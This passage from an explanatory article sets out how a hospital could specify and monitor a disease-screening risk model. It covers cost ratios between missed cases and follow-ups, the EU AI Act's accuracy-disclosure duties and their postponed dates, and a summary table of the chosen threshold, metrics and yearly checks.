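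People will also disagree about how to weigh missed cases against unnecessary follow-ups. This doesn't affect the hospital's choice of model, but if the curves crossed within the disputed range, someone with authority would have to set the ratio. The hospital could also let patients choose, for instance by offering a follow-up to anyone with a risk above 3% and recommending it above 5%.

### What the EU AI Act requires

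In the European Union, vendors of high-risk AI systems will have to disclose part of this specification. Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the instructions for these systems to state their levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". The article requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum score and specifies no metric. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article doesn't mention calibration or net benefit, so a hospital that wants those figures should ask for them in its contract.

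These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products under EU safety legislation. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would apply if the screening model counts as high-risk for that reason. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers must also have a system and a plan for monitoring their products after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template.

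### The hospital's specification

The hospital can record its choices on one page, which it should revise when the costs, the patients or the treatment change.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whom to call back for a follow-up examination |
| Who bears the errors | Mainly patients; doctors set the cost ratio after consulting them |
| Target | Disease that a follow-up examination would find |
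| Training data | Clinic A's records and the examined patients from both clinics |
| Loss | Log loss without cost weights |
| Output | Probability of disease, recalibrated on the hospital's patients |
| Calibration check | A curve for each clinic, with most attention to risks of 3–10% |
| Threshold | 5%, from a cost ratio of 19 to 1 |
| Main metric | Net benefit at thresholds from 3% to 10% |
| Also reported | AUC, calibration plot and distribution of predicted risks |
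| Benchmark | Data from several hospitals, for the shortlist only |
| Chosen model | Model A, recalibrated |
| Local test | Hidden predictions first, then 1,500 examinations above the threshold and 2,000 below it |
| Yearly monitoring | Investigate if 1,500 callbacks yield fewer than 145 or more than 195 cases, or if 500 patients below the threshold include six or more |
| Benefit to patients | Attendance and stage of disease at diagnosis, compared in a randomised trial if other hospitals join |
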